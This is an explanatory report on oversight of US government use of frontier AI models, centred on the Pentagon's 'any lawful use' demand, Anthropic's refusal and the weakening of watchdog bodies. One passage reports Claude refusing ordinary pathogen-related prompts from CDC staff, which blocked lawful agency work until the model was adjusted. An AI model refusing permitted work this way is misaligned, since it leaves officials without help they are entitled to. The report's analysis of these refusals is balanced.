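# Accountability for government use of frontier AI models under weak oversight

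## How governments obtain AI models and who can hold them to account

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A few private companies train these models, which include the ones behind Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. Governments mostly buy access to them instead of building their own. Officials use them for common tasks, such as drafting, summarizing and writing code, and for work that only states do, such as foreign intelligence. US intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude, made by Anthropic, since 2024.

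Accountability for government use of AI models concerns who can check what an agency does with a model and what happens if the agency breaks the law. Older tools of government raise the same questions, and democracies have auditors, courts and legislative committees to address them. AI models also involve a private developer, the company that trains the model, which has its own rules about what customers may do. How far those rules bind a state depends a good deal on how officials get access to the model.

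### From the developer to the official

Much of the public detail about this route comes from a lawsuit. In early 2026 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) moved to exclude Anthropic as a supplier after the company refused to drop two limits on military use. Anthropic sued, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how Claude reaches a military user in an August 27 ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

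Anthropic trains a model for government customers, Claude Gov, which has different safeguards from the public version. National security users have had it since March 2025. Anthropic hands the finished model to the Pentagon or to a main defense contractor and has no further part in the deployment. Cloud firms and the Pentagon then test the model without Anthropic's supervision. They give it prompts (written requests) that imitate the intended work, and compare its answers with earlier baselines and with what people produce. If the Pentagon approves the model, it goes onto the agency's network, where officials can use it directly or through a contractor's software that includes Claude.

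The government also vets the company. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency took 18 months to grant Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government, authorized Claude for the most sensitive kinds of unclassified cloud work.

Civilian agencies have a shorter route. GSA negotiates offers that any agency can take up, and its August 2025 agreement with Anthropic covered all three branches of government. The Department of Health and Human Services got ChatGPT through one of these "OneGov" deals and gave its staff Claude a couple of months later, according to FedScoop's *HHS rolls out Claude departmentwide*. Agencies can also use a model through a tool with a different name. Reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have a tool called Elsa, and Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude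 AI tool as Trump seeks full government blacklisting* cites a report that Elsa was originally built on Claude. A list of the FDA's software would not necessarily show which company's model each tool uses.

Once Claude is on a national security network, Anthropic cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The model is static, so it does not drift or degrade on its own. Anthropic cannot update it like ordinary software and has to train a replacement to change anything. The Pentagon then tests the replacement again and installs it when it chooses. The government can cut off access itself. When President Trump ordered agencies on February 27, 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products, the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude the same day.

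These technical facts rest on declarations by two Anthropic executives, which are weaker evidence than an outside audit would be. But the Pentagon had a strong reason to dispute them, because its case had begun with the fear that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. It produced no evidence for that fear and had stopped arguing the point by the summer.

### Which safeguards survive on a classified network

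The public version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, so it refuses some requests. Automated monitoring checks for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Customers also agree to Anthropic's usage policy, a contract that lists what they may not do with the model.

The effects of training remain when a model moves to a classified network, because they are part of the model. But the developer can train a government-specific model to answer requests that the public one would refuse.

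Very little of the monitoring remains. Claude Gov has a limited safeguard that gives prompts a risk score and records it, but the safeguard cannot block a prompt or influence the answer. Anthropic cannot see the scores, so only someone at the government or its contractor could read them.

Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work was already looser than its public one, and by January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described this policy as a purely contractual limit, since Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and cannot directly see what the Pentagon does. A breach could go on for years without the company knowing. If it did find out, it could complain,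 sue or decline to renew the contract, like any other supplier. Declining to renew gives it some leverage, because a static model becomes outdated and the Pentagon has to return to a developer whenever it wants a better one.

A 2025 episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) illustrates the difference between the versions. The CDC was using the general commercial model, and Claude refused some of its staff's prompts. The court did not describe the prompts, but Claude probably refused them because a disease agency's ordinary questions about pathogens resemble those that developers least want a model to answer for the public. When Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with the government and the intermediary firms to make the model usable for the CDC's mission. The government's lawyers later cited the episode as a reason to distrust the company, but the court found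 no sign that the CDC suspected malice or negligence, or that it disliked the solution.

A safeguard that makes sense for an anonymous member of the public can get in the way of an official doing a lawful job. This is a good practical argument for government-specific models. But each refusal the developer removes was also a crude check on officials whose purposes were not lawful. After the change, the agency decides which purposes are proper.

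The military has a further reason to deny suppliers access to its prompts and control over its models. A supplier that could read classified prompts would be a security risk, and one that could switch off a model during an operation could block military decisions without a democratic mandate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted the principle in a public statement in February 2026, writing that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and not to private companies. But a developer that cannot read prompts or switch off its model also cannot be relied on to detect or stop misuse. Any checking of prompts on a classified network has to be done by people within the state.

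### Who can learn, ask and punish

Accountability consists of the powers to learn of a use, demand reasons for it, and impose a consequence. Different institutions or people can hold these powers. For example, a newspaper that can only learn of a use may prompt a committee that can demand reasons, and the committee may refer the matter to someone who can stop the use. In the United States, seven channels matter most, and their powers differ greatly.

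Inspectors general are the best placed to learn how an agency uses AI. Each works inside an agency, audits and investigates it, and reports to both its head and Congress. They can obtain internal documents, including classified ones, so they could in principle examine the risk scores that Anthropic cannot see. They can also ask for explanations and publish their assessments. They can make recommendations and refer suspected crimes to prosecutors, but they cannot order an agency to stop anything. At the Pentagon, the secretary may also halt an inquiry that touches on operational plans or intelligence, provided that Congress is told.

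The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is outside the executive branch and audits it for Congress. It has a legal right to agency records, though intelligence agencies have often resisted providing them. It publishes much of its work. It can press an agency to explain its decisions, but like the inspectors, it can only recommend changes.

Congressional committees can subpoena documents, question officials under oath and take away an agency's funding through the budget. But the majority party decides whether to use these powers, and the committees begin with whatever information the agency chooses to send. The statute under which the Pentagon acted against Anthropic requires the secretary to tell the committees which less severe measures he considered and why they were inadequate. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, sent six identical notices that did not include this explanation, and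 the committees did not ask for more information.

Courts can force a government to give its reasons and can block its actions. Anthropic saw the documents behind its exclusion only after it sued, and it won an order suspending the measures 17 days after filing. But courts act only when someone who has been harmed brings a case. A company that loses its contracts knows it has been harmed and can pay lawyers, while a person whose name a model has picked out of a database may never find out.

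Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request documents from any federal agency and sue if it refuses. The act exempts classified material, companies' trade secrets and much internal deliberation, which together make up a large part of a military AI contract. It also covers only existing records, so an agency that keeps no log of prompts has none to release. Requesters have no right to an explanation of the documents they receive.

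The press has no formal power to demand reasons or punish anyone, but it is often the first outside government to learn how agencies use AI models. FedScoop learned of the health department's Claude launch from an internal announcement it had obtained. When the department withdrew Claude in 2026, the news site NOTUS learned of it from an email to staff. An anonymous FDA employee also told NOTUS that there was no substitute for Claude in study reviews and regulatory writing, and that the agency had spent a year training reviewers to write prompts. This account described officials' use of the model more specifically than any procurement notice would, but it depended on one person's willingness to talk.

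The main privacy body is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* as an independent, nonpartisan board of experts that analyzes and reports on the government's counterterrorism work. The board can look into classified programs, question the agencies that run them and publish its view, but it cannot stop a program. It also has no authority over most uses of AI outside counterterrorism.

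### Weak oversight and the dismissals of 2025

Oversight is weak when the bodies meant to check an agency lack the independence, information, staff or power to do so. Some of this weakness is by design, as with auditors who can only make recommendations, and some results from decisions made since January 2025. For example, the administration closed offices at the Department of Homeland Security that investigated complaints. The decisions with the widest reach concerned the independence of oversight bodies.

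Days after returning to the White House, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general. The only reason he gave was "changing priorities," according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge declines to reinstate eight inspectors general fired by Trump*. The Inspector General Act requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and a proper rationale, and he gave neither. Eight of the dismissed officials sued. Their former agencies included the Pentagon and the health department, according to CBS News. Both are large users of Claude.

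"President Trump violated the IGA. That much is obvious," Judge Ana Reyes wrote in her ruling of September 24, 2025, referring to the Inspector General Act. But she declined to reinstate the dismissed inspectors general. An injunction requires irreparable harm, and she reasoned that the president could lawfully dismiss them again once he had given notice. They had therefore lost at most 30 days at work, which she did not consider irreparable, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). She left open whether the notice rule is constitutional. The ruling also showed how little the act protects inspectors general, since a president can lawfully dismiss them with a month's notice and an explanation. Mark Greenblatt, whom Trump had dismissed as inspector general of the Interior Department and who had not joined the suit, told Government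 Executive (2025) that he hoped the decision would lead to better protections.

The privacy board lost most of its members in the same month. It has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. The White House pressed the board's three Democrats to resign and then removed two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten; the third, the chair Sharon Bradford Franklin, had already planned to leave, according to The Record. One Republican, Beth Williams, remained. Without a quorum, the board cannot open or close projects, though its staff may continue work the members had already approved.

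In April 2026 the board's staff published a largely favorable report on Section 702, the law that lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants. The law was due to expire that month. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reported that civil liberties groups doubted the findings. The staff may well have been right about Section 702, but a favorable report from a board with one member is unlikely to persuade skeptics, so the agencies also lose the benefit of a credible endorsement.

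LeBlanc and Felten initially did better in court than the inspectors general. Judge Reggie Walton declared their removal null and void in May 2025. Six weeks later the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended his order. In October it put the appeal on hold to wait for the Supreme Court's decision in a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025).

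### The case for presidential control

The administration's argument begins with Article II of the Constitution, which gives the executive power to the president and charges him with seeing that the laws are faithfully executed. The administration reasons that officials who use that power act on his behalf and that voters hold him responsible for what they do, so he must be able to hire and fire them at will. Michigan Public (2025) reported this as the White House's position in the early dismissal cases, and Judge Justin Walker of the D.C. Circuit endorsed it in a concurring opinion.

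On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court largely agreed. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, it held 6–3 that Congress could not protect FTC commissioners from dismissal without cause, and it overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that independent agencies had relied on. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the president must be able to remove subordinates if they are to answer to him and he is to answer to the people. He added that Congress may create independent bodies to help with its own work but may not "foist" them on the president, in a passage quoted by Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. GAO seems safe on this reasoning because it works for Congress. The next day, the Court declined to hear the case of a dismissed member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, as Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter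 Decision* reported. The board hears appeals from federal employees, including those who say their agency punished them for exposing wrongdoing.

The argument for letting a president dismiss watchdogs has real force, because an investigator whom nobody can remove is unaccountable, and unelected watchdogs can be lazy, partisan or wrong. But voters can hold a president responsible for an official's actions only if they can learn what the official did. When an agency runs a model on a closed network, watchdogs inside the executive branch are among the few people who could tell them. A president who can dismiss those watchdogs at will has considerable control over the evidence voters use to judge him.

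It is unclear whether *Slaughter* applies to such watchdogs. In *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, the Congressional Research Service interprets the decision as covering the FTC and, likely, other commissions that wield executive power, such as the power to sue in federal court, issue binding rules and adjudicate claims. The privacy board studies and reports but has none of these powers. Roberts acknowledged that some offices carry no executive power, but his examples were courts and the Federal Reserve, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), and neither looks much like an oversight board.

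The government also has a narrower argument that does not depend on the Constitution. In its August 2025 appeal brief, summarized in MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025), the Justice Department contended that Congress never clearly protected the board's members from removal. If the judges accept that, they need not decide how far *Slaughter* extends.

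The same court has meanwhile shown that it will still enforce an explicit limit on dismissal set by Congress. On November 10, 2026, it upheld an order that stopped the leaders of the US Agency for Global Media from firing the director of Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster, without the approval of a separate advisory board. Judge Pillard (2026), in *Abramowitz v. Lake*, found that requirement consistent with Article II. The ruling gives LeBlanc and Felten some support, although their statute is much less explicit. Their appeal appears to have been undecided three days later, when James (2026) defended the board in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, written for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Until the judges rule, the stay of July 2025 keeps both men off the board.

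## The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" and Anthropic's refusal

An any-lawful-use clause in a contract lets the government use a model for any legal purpose, even one the developer's usage policy prohibits. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept such a clause. Anthropic agreed to most of what the Pentagon wanted and refused the rest on February 26, 2026.

### From the July 2025 agreement to the refusal

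In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to bring AI into the department's work. The Pentagon did not treat the company's usage restrictions as a security risk at the time, according to an August 2026 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. That ruling is the main source on the negotiation.

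The disagreement arose during talks about a later deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform through which the Pentagon wants to give its three million civilian and military staff access to commercial AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses."

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on the mass surveillance of Americans. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic said it supported all other lawful national security uses. The two restrictions were fairly narrow. The first covered "fully autonomous weapons," which would not seem to include software that helps a person choose a target, and the second did not protect foreigners.

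From December 4, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, argued over the exceptions by email and traded draft contract language. On weapons, Amodei objected that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He also worried about reliability in surveillance, because the model might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He further argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that lawmakers did not have in mind when they wrote the existing rules. Anthropic later added that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. Better models would weaken the argument about reliability but strengthen the one about existing law, because they would make mass surveillance easier.

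Hegseth set the Pentagon's position while the emails continued. In his *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), a memorandum dated January 9, he gave procurement officials 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also told the department to use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Most of the memorandum is about speed. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," alignment being the degree to which a model does what people intend. He also created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

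On January 15, Amodei sent Michael a detailed explanation of the guardrails Anthropic proposed. He wrote that Anthropic had based them on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. By then, both sides were also making their case in public. Amodei published a long essay that called for a hard line against AI abuses within democracies, and Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars."

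The two men met on February 24. This account of the meeting comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, and the government has not disputed it. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He did not suggest that Claude was unsafe or insecure. He then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk (a finding meant for suppliers who endanger national security systems) and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires.

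Amodei answered in a public statement a day before the deadline. He said that some uses of AI can undermine democratic values and that others are beyond what the technology can do safely. He wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it requested.

### The case for the Pentagon's position

Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces through a secretary confirmed by the Senate. Congress writes the laws that bind them both and funds military operations. Nobody elected Anthropic's executives, who can change their usage policy when they like. A supplier that forbids what Congress has allowed is making a small part of defense policy on its own authority. The two limits Anthropic chose may appeal to many people, but the same power would let another developer refuse to support an ally it disliked or a war its staff opposed. Hegseth made this argument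 much more angrily when he wrote on February 27 that "unelected tech executives" would not determine the destiny of the armed forces.

Company-specific limits would also be hard to follow in practice. The Pentagon buys from several developers, and contractors may combine their models in one product. If each developer kept its own list of prohibited uses, an officer would need to know which model was running and what its developer meant by a word such as "mass," whereas the law applies equally to every model.

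The most concrete worry is that the Pentagon would have to call Anthropic in real time to get an exception to one of the company's limits. In a declaration for the lawsuit, Michael alleged that Anthropic's leaders had said this at a meeting on December 4, 2025. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) denied that Anthropic had ever wanted a part in operational decisions and said the exceptions concerned broad areas of use. The court found no evidence that the company had sought any restriction on operations beyond its usage policy. Michael gave his account in late March, after the dispute had reached the courts, so it deserves some caution.

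Still, the two accounts could both be true. An offer to consider exceptions can seem flexible during contract negotiations, yet require a commander under missile attack to call Anthropic for permission. A ban without exceptions would avoid the call, but only by ruling out that use entirely. This is a good argument against at least some limits on autonomous weapons, but it has little bearing on mass surveillance, which an agency plans over months and could discuss with its supplier or with Congress.

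The claim that Anthropic wanted a veto is weaker. Both sides accepted in court that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help remove Claude from the Pentagon's systems. Hegseth himself said that other developers were willing to sell without such limits. A refusal to sell would come close to a veto only if every capable developer also refused, or if the Pentagon depended on a model it could not replace.

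### What the clause changes

An any-lawful-use clause leaves the law unchanged but removes the developer's contractual grounds to object to lawful uses, which could otherwise breach the contract. The developer can object only if a use is unlawful, and it would have to prove this without being able to read the prompts on a classified network. The remaining protection depends on what the law prohibits and who interprets it.

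The Federation of American Scientists' *What exactly does "all lawful use" of AI mean?* (2026) describes lawfulness as a minimum standard that will look less and less reliable as AI improves. It is also skeptical of the alternative, company red lines, which it considers mainly a signal unless enforceable technical and contractual safeguards back them.

### First example: buying data on millions of residents

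Suppose an agency buys location records and browsing histories from data brokers, which collect them from phone apps and advertisers. It then uses a model to write a profile of each of ten million US residents, covering where they sleep and work, whom they meet, and which clinics, churches and protests they attend. If each profile took an analyst four hours, the work would occupy 20,000 analysts for a year, whereas a model would be limited mainly by computing time.

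The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to search a home or a phone. It is much less clear whether the amendment protects records a person has given to a company. Under the third-party doctrine, which the Supreme Court developed in *United States v. Miller* (1976) on bank records and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) on dialed phone numbers, people lose their expectation of privacy in information they hand over voluntarily. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court refused to extend this doctrine to a week or more of location records from a phone company, so police need a warrant to get them. The Court reasoned that such records reveal too much of a person's life and that nobody really volunteers them by carrying a phone.

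*Carpenter* arguably covers the profiles, but it concerned records that the government had forced a company to hand over and did not address records that a broker sells willingly. The Court also expressly put aside collection for foreign affairs and national security. An agency's lawyer can argue that buying what any advertiser may buy is not a search. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency took this view in a January 2021 memo to Congress, saying that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for commercially available data. A lawyer on the other side would answer that the privacy interest is the same whether the government buys the records or compels a company to hand them over. That lawyer could also cite a 2021 precedent on aggregation, in which the federal appeals court in Richmond ruled against Baltimore's aerial surveillance of the whole city because police could use the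 stored images to reconstruct individuals' movements.

Statutes leave a similar gap. The Stored Communications Act stops phone and internet providers from volunteering customer records to the government, but it does not cover most data brokers, so an app can sell data to a broker, who can then sell it to an agency. In April 2024, the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have required a court order for much of this data, but the Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts records of how Americans exercise their First Amendment rights, which would cover attendance at churches and protests, but it exempts authorized law enforcement work.

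The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act adds less protection than one might expect, because it regulates wiretaps and similar methods of acquiring communications, and an ordinary purchase of commercial records falls outside its main definitions. *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of 'All Lawful Use'* (Allison-Hope and Levine, 2026) points out that surveillance under the act's Section 702 targets foreigners but also collects large amounts of Americans' data. The paper cites Section 702 and the lack of a federal privacy law as evidence that US law falls short of international human rights standards.

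For intelligence agencies, the main limits on purchased data are rules that the executive branch can rewrite by itself. Executive Order 12333 and the Pentagon procedures under it require an authorized mission, such as counterintelligence, before an intelligence unit collects information about Americans. That requirement is a real obstacle to profiling ten million people at random. But the same procedures count data that the public can buy as publicly available, which makes it easier to collect. They also require senior officials to consider the volume and sensitivity of a large collection, and a 2024 policy from the director of national intelligence added safeguards for sensitive purchases.

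Nearly every rule in this area governs how an agency obtains data. Few treat analyzing data the agency already holds as a new intrusion, though AI models make that analysis much easier. The Federation of American Scientists noted that inference across many datasets can change what surveillance is possible in practice, even if the agency obtained each dataset legally. A report by advisers to the director of national intelligence, written before the current models existed and declassified in 2023, came close to this conclusion. It found that commercial data covered nearly everyone and included information that agencies could once have obtained only through targeted collection, if at all.

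An agency lawyer could therefore approve the profiling project in good faith, at least if it had a plausible intelligence purpose, and a challenger would have a respectable case against it. Under an any-lawful-use clause, Anthropic would have no clear ground for complaint until a court decided whether the project was legal. The project would breach the contract whether or not it was legal if Anthropic kept the exception it wanted, although someone would still have to tell the company about it. Amodei's claim that the law has not caught up with AI seems well founded.

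The president later issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on June 5, 2026. It bars national security agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities," according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). This would stop a rogue analyst, but it adds no restriction on an authorized program that the agency's lawyers consider lawful. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, dismissed the memorandum's references to constitutional rights as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

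### Second example: a model that selects targets

Suppose a model analyzes drone video, intercepted calls and location data and produces a ranked list of people and buildings to strike. An officer might approve each target, or the system might send the coordinates straight to armed drones.

The laws of war apply to both versions. They require an attacker to distinguish fighters from civilians, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage, and to take feasible precautions. They do not specify how much of this judgment a machine may contribute. The more specific American rule is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised by the Biden administration in January 2023.

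The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Federation of American Scientists reported this wording when the first version appeared. The system without human approval fits the definition, but the directive does not ban it. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the revision, told reporters that "the directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

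Instead, the Department of Defense directive sets requirements. Among other things, a weapon must perform reliably under realistic conditions, the people who use it must follow the law of war, and its design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive most of this review, but not the legal part, if there is an urgent military need.

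Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version of the directive says what level of judgment is "appropriate" or who determines it. The vagueness has a sensible purpose, because a ship's guns may have to shoot down a missile faster than a person can react, while a strike on an apartment building leaves more time for thought. But it also means that the directive mostly sets out a procedure rather than a prohibition.

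The version with an approving officer may be exempt even from the procedure, because software that suggests targets to a person is arguably a decision-making tool and not a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, argues that the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security, a legal forum, published a milder criticism in July 2026, arguing that the directive's definitions need tightening but not an overhaul.

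Anthropic's own exception would not have settled this case either. A weapon is not fully autonomous if an officer approves each target, even after only a few seconds' glance. The exception would have blocked a direct link from the model to the drones, but it would have left the more likely arrangement, with an officer giving quick approvals, to the Pentagon's judgment.

The directive may also change soon. NSPM-11 ordered the secretary to update it within 90 days, by early September 2026, but the 2023 version appears to be the latest public one. Because the directive is internal policy, a secretary can rewrite it without Congress, and the board in Hegseth's January memorandum can waive requirements of this kind. Each of these changes would apply automatically under a contract that allows any lawful use. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would write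 the human judgment requirement into statute, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A secretary could not waive a statute, but the bill keeps the directive's word "appropriate" in the requirement.

### Who decides what is lawful

In both examples, the first person to judge legality is a lawyer who works for the government. Federal courts do not give advisory opinions, so someone inside the government has to decide whether an operation is legal before it starts. Government lawyers do sometimes say no. On the hardest questions, agencies can ask the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the executive branch and are often unpublished.

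Secret legal advice can be wrong for a long time before anyone corrects it. From 2006, the National Security Agency collected records of most Americans' phone calls under a statute that allowed it to obtain records "relevant" to an investigation. Executive branch lawyers defended this interpretation, and a court that sits in secret accepted it. The public learned of the program from Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013. Two years later, a federal appeals court held that the statute had never authorized the program. Shortly before the leaks, in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court turned away a challenge to a different surveillance program because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to intercept their own communications.

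Those lawyers worked under stronger supervision than exists now. President Trump has dismissed inspectors general, and Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025. Congress may also find it harder to learn from suppliers about contested uses. On November 20, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring, the president ordered federal contractors to tell the White House immediately when Congress asks about their work with the executive branch, and to withhold communications that the administration considers privileged.

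Whether a private company is a better judge depends on the question. A developer has tested its model more thoroughly than most customers have and knows more about how it fails, so Anthropic's opinion that Claude was not ready to choose whom to kill deserved weight as technical advice. Its opinion on the proper limits of surveillance does not have the same authority, because Anthropic has commercial interests, answers to no voters and cannot see the intelligence that might justify a program. The Pentagon's objection to rule by executives therefore applies fully to decisions about surveillance.

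Allison-Hope and Levine accept that it seems reasonable for governments, not shareholders or founders, to decide how the state uses a product. But they argue that companies should follow international human rights standards when national law falls short of them, as the United Nations' principles on business and human rights recommend. They add that a company that accepts "all lawful use" in Washington will find it harder to resist the same demand from a more repressive government. This point is persuasive because developers sell in many countries, and what is lawful differs greatly among them. They also argue that governments may ignore their own laws, but this is a weaker reason to prefer a contract with usage limits over one that allows any lawful use, because a government willing to break the law in secret would probably break a usage policy too.

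A company's refusal is probably a modest additional check. It cannot settle what the law means or stop the government from buying elsewhere, but it can make a disagreement public. Few people outside the field were discussing purchased data and language models before Anthropic refused. Congress could decide these questions with more legitimacy than the company or the Pentagon's lawyers, but until it does, the executive branch decides them alone.

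NSPM-11 makes such refusals harder. It directs national security agencies to use contract clauses ensuring that no company can block, disable or materially alter an AI system the agencies rely on. It also directs them to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. Crowell & Moring interpreted this as aimed at developers that want to limit how the government uses their products.

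### The clause for civilian contracts

In March 2026, GSA proposed a similar standard for civilian agencies' AI contracts. The draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would give the government an irrevocable license to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the duration of the contract. It would override any conflicting terms from the supplier.

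The draft also went beyond the Pentagon's wording by stating that an AI system "must not refuse" to produce outputs or conduct analyses because of the supplier's discretionary policies. Under the next sentence, this did not require the supplier to retrain the model or change its weights, the numbers that training produces. The two sentences are hard to interpret together. A supplier would presumably have had to switch off filters outside the model, but refusals that result from training could have remained, even though a developer's policies also shape the training.

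Other parts of the draft would have helped with accountability. It required suppliers to provide an audit trail summarizing the steps between a prompt and an answer, and tools for keeping detailed records of how the system processed government data. An inspector general could have used these records, but the developer mostly could not, because the draft restricted its staff from looking at government data except where the service or an incident strictly required it. The parties could agree to revise the license for an individual order, so a developer with enough bargaining power could have restored some limits.

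Companies immediately objected to the draft's breadth, its unlimited license, GSA's use of an informal process, and a ban on foreign components that would have covered even open-source code, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). Civil society critics Allison-Hope and Levine were instead concerned that the draft extended the dispute from military to domestic government use of AI, at a time when federal agents were using AI to track migrants and protesters in Minnesota.

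GSA extended the comment period and published a much-revised version on June 17. The revision drops both the license for any lawful purpose and the ban on refusals. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the government may use a model only for the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order, and only with the commercially available features needed to fulfill that contract or order. An agency that buys a model to summarize medical research could not use that license to screen visa applicants. But the agency helps write the scope of work, and a broad enough description could restore much of what GSA removed.

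The redraft is stricter on what the administration calls unbiased AI. Suppliers must now ensure that a model is truthful and free of ideological manipulation, whereas the March version required only "commercial efforts" to keep it so. Jenner & Block warned that this could cause trouble for suppliers whose models have built-in safety policies, and advised them to record when a model declines a government request. An official who wanted to punish a refusal might still try to present it as ideological bias. The redraft also removes the freedom to renegotiate terms order by order, so the contracting officer must authorize any change in writing.

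PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, welcomed the narrower license in its August 3 comments but objected to the compliance burden. It called some obligations unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's involvement. These developers may not know that their model is part of a federal contract.

The clause was not binding at that point and does not appear to have become binding since. GSA said in the notice accompanying the redraft, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), that it was gathering comments before deciding whether to proceed by formal rulemaking, a quicker deviation from its existing rules, or both. The Pentagon's requirement had no comparable round of public comment because Hegseth imposed it by internal memorandum.

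## Two court rulings on the exclusion of Anthropic

Anthropic sued in two courts over its exclusion because the Pentagon had acted under two statutes, and disputes under each go to a different court. In August 2026, a district judge in San Francisco ruled for the company on nearly every claim. A month later, a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the other statute. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems, but most other agencies are barred from carrying out the president's order to stop using it.

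### The measures of February 27 to March 6

At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, February 27, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social telling every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. He said the government would not do business with the company again, and gave the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on Claude six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the transition.

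A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." Taken literally, this barred a firm that makes boots for the army from using Claude to answer its customers' emails. Lawyers call such a measure a secondary boycott because it punishes a company through those who do business with it.

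The Pentagon completed the formal paperwork afterward. On Monday, March 2, Emil Michael, who was still negotiating with Anthropic, finished a four-page memorandum on the risk the company posed. Hegseth made the formal determination the next day, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. The Pentagon relied on section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code and section 4713 of title 41. On March 5 or 6 (the two courts give different dates), its chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from Pentagon systems within 180 days and to write the ban into current and future defense contracts.

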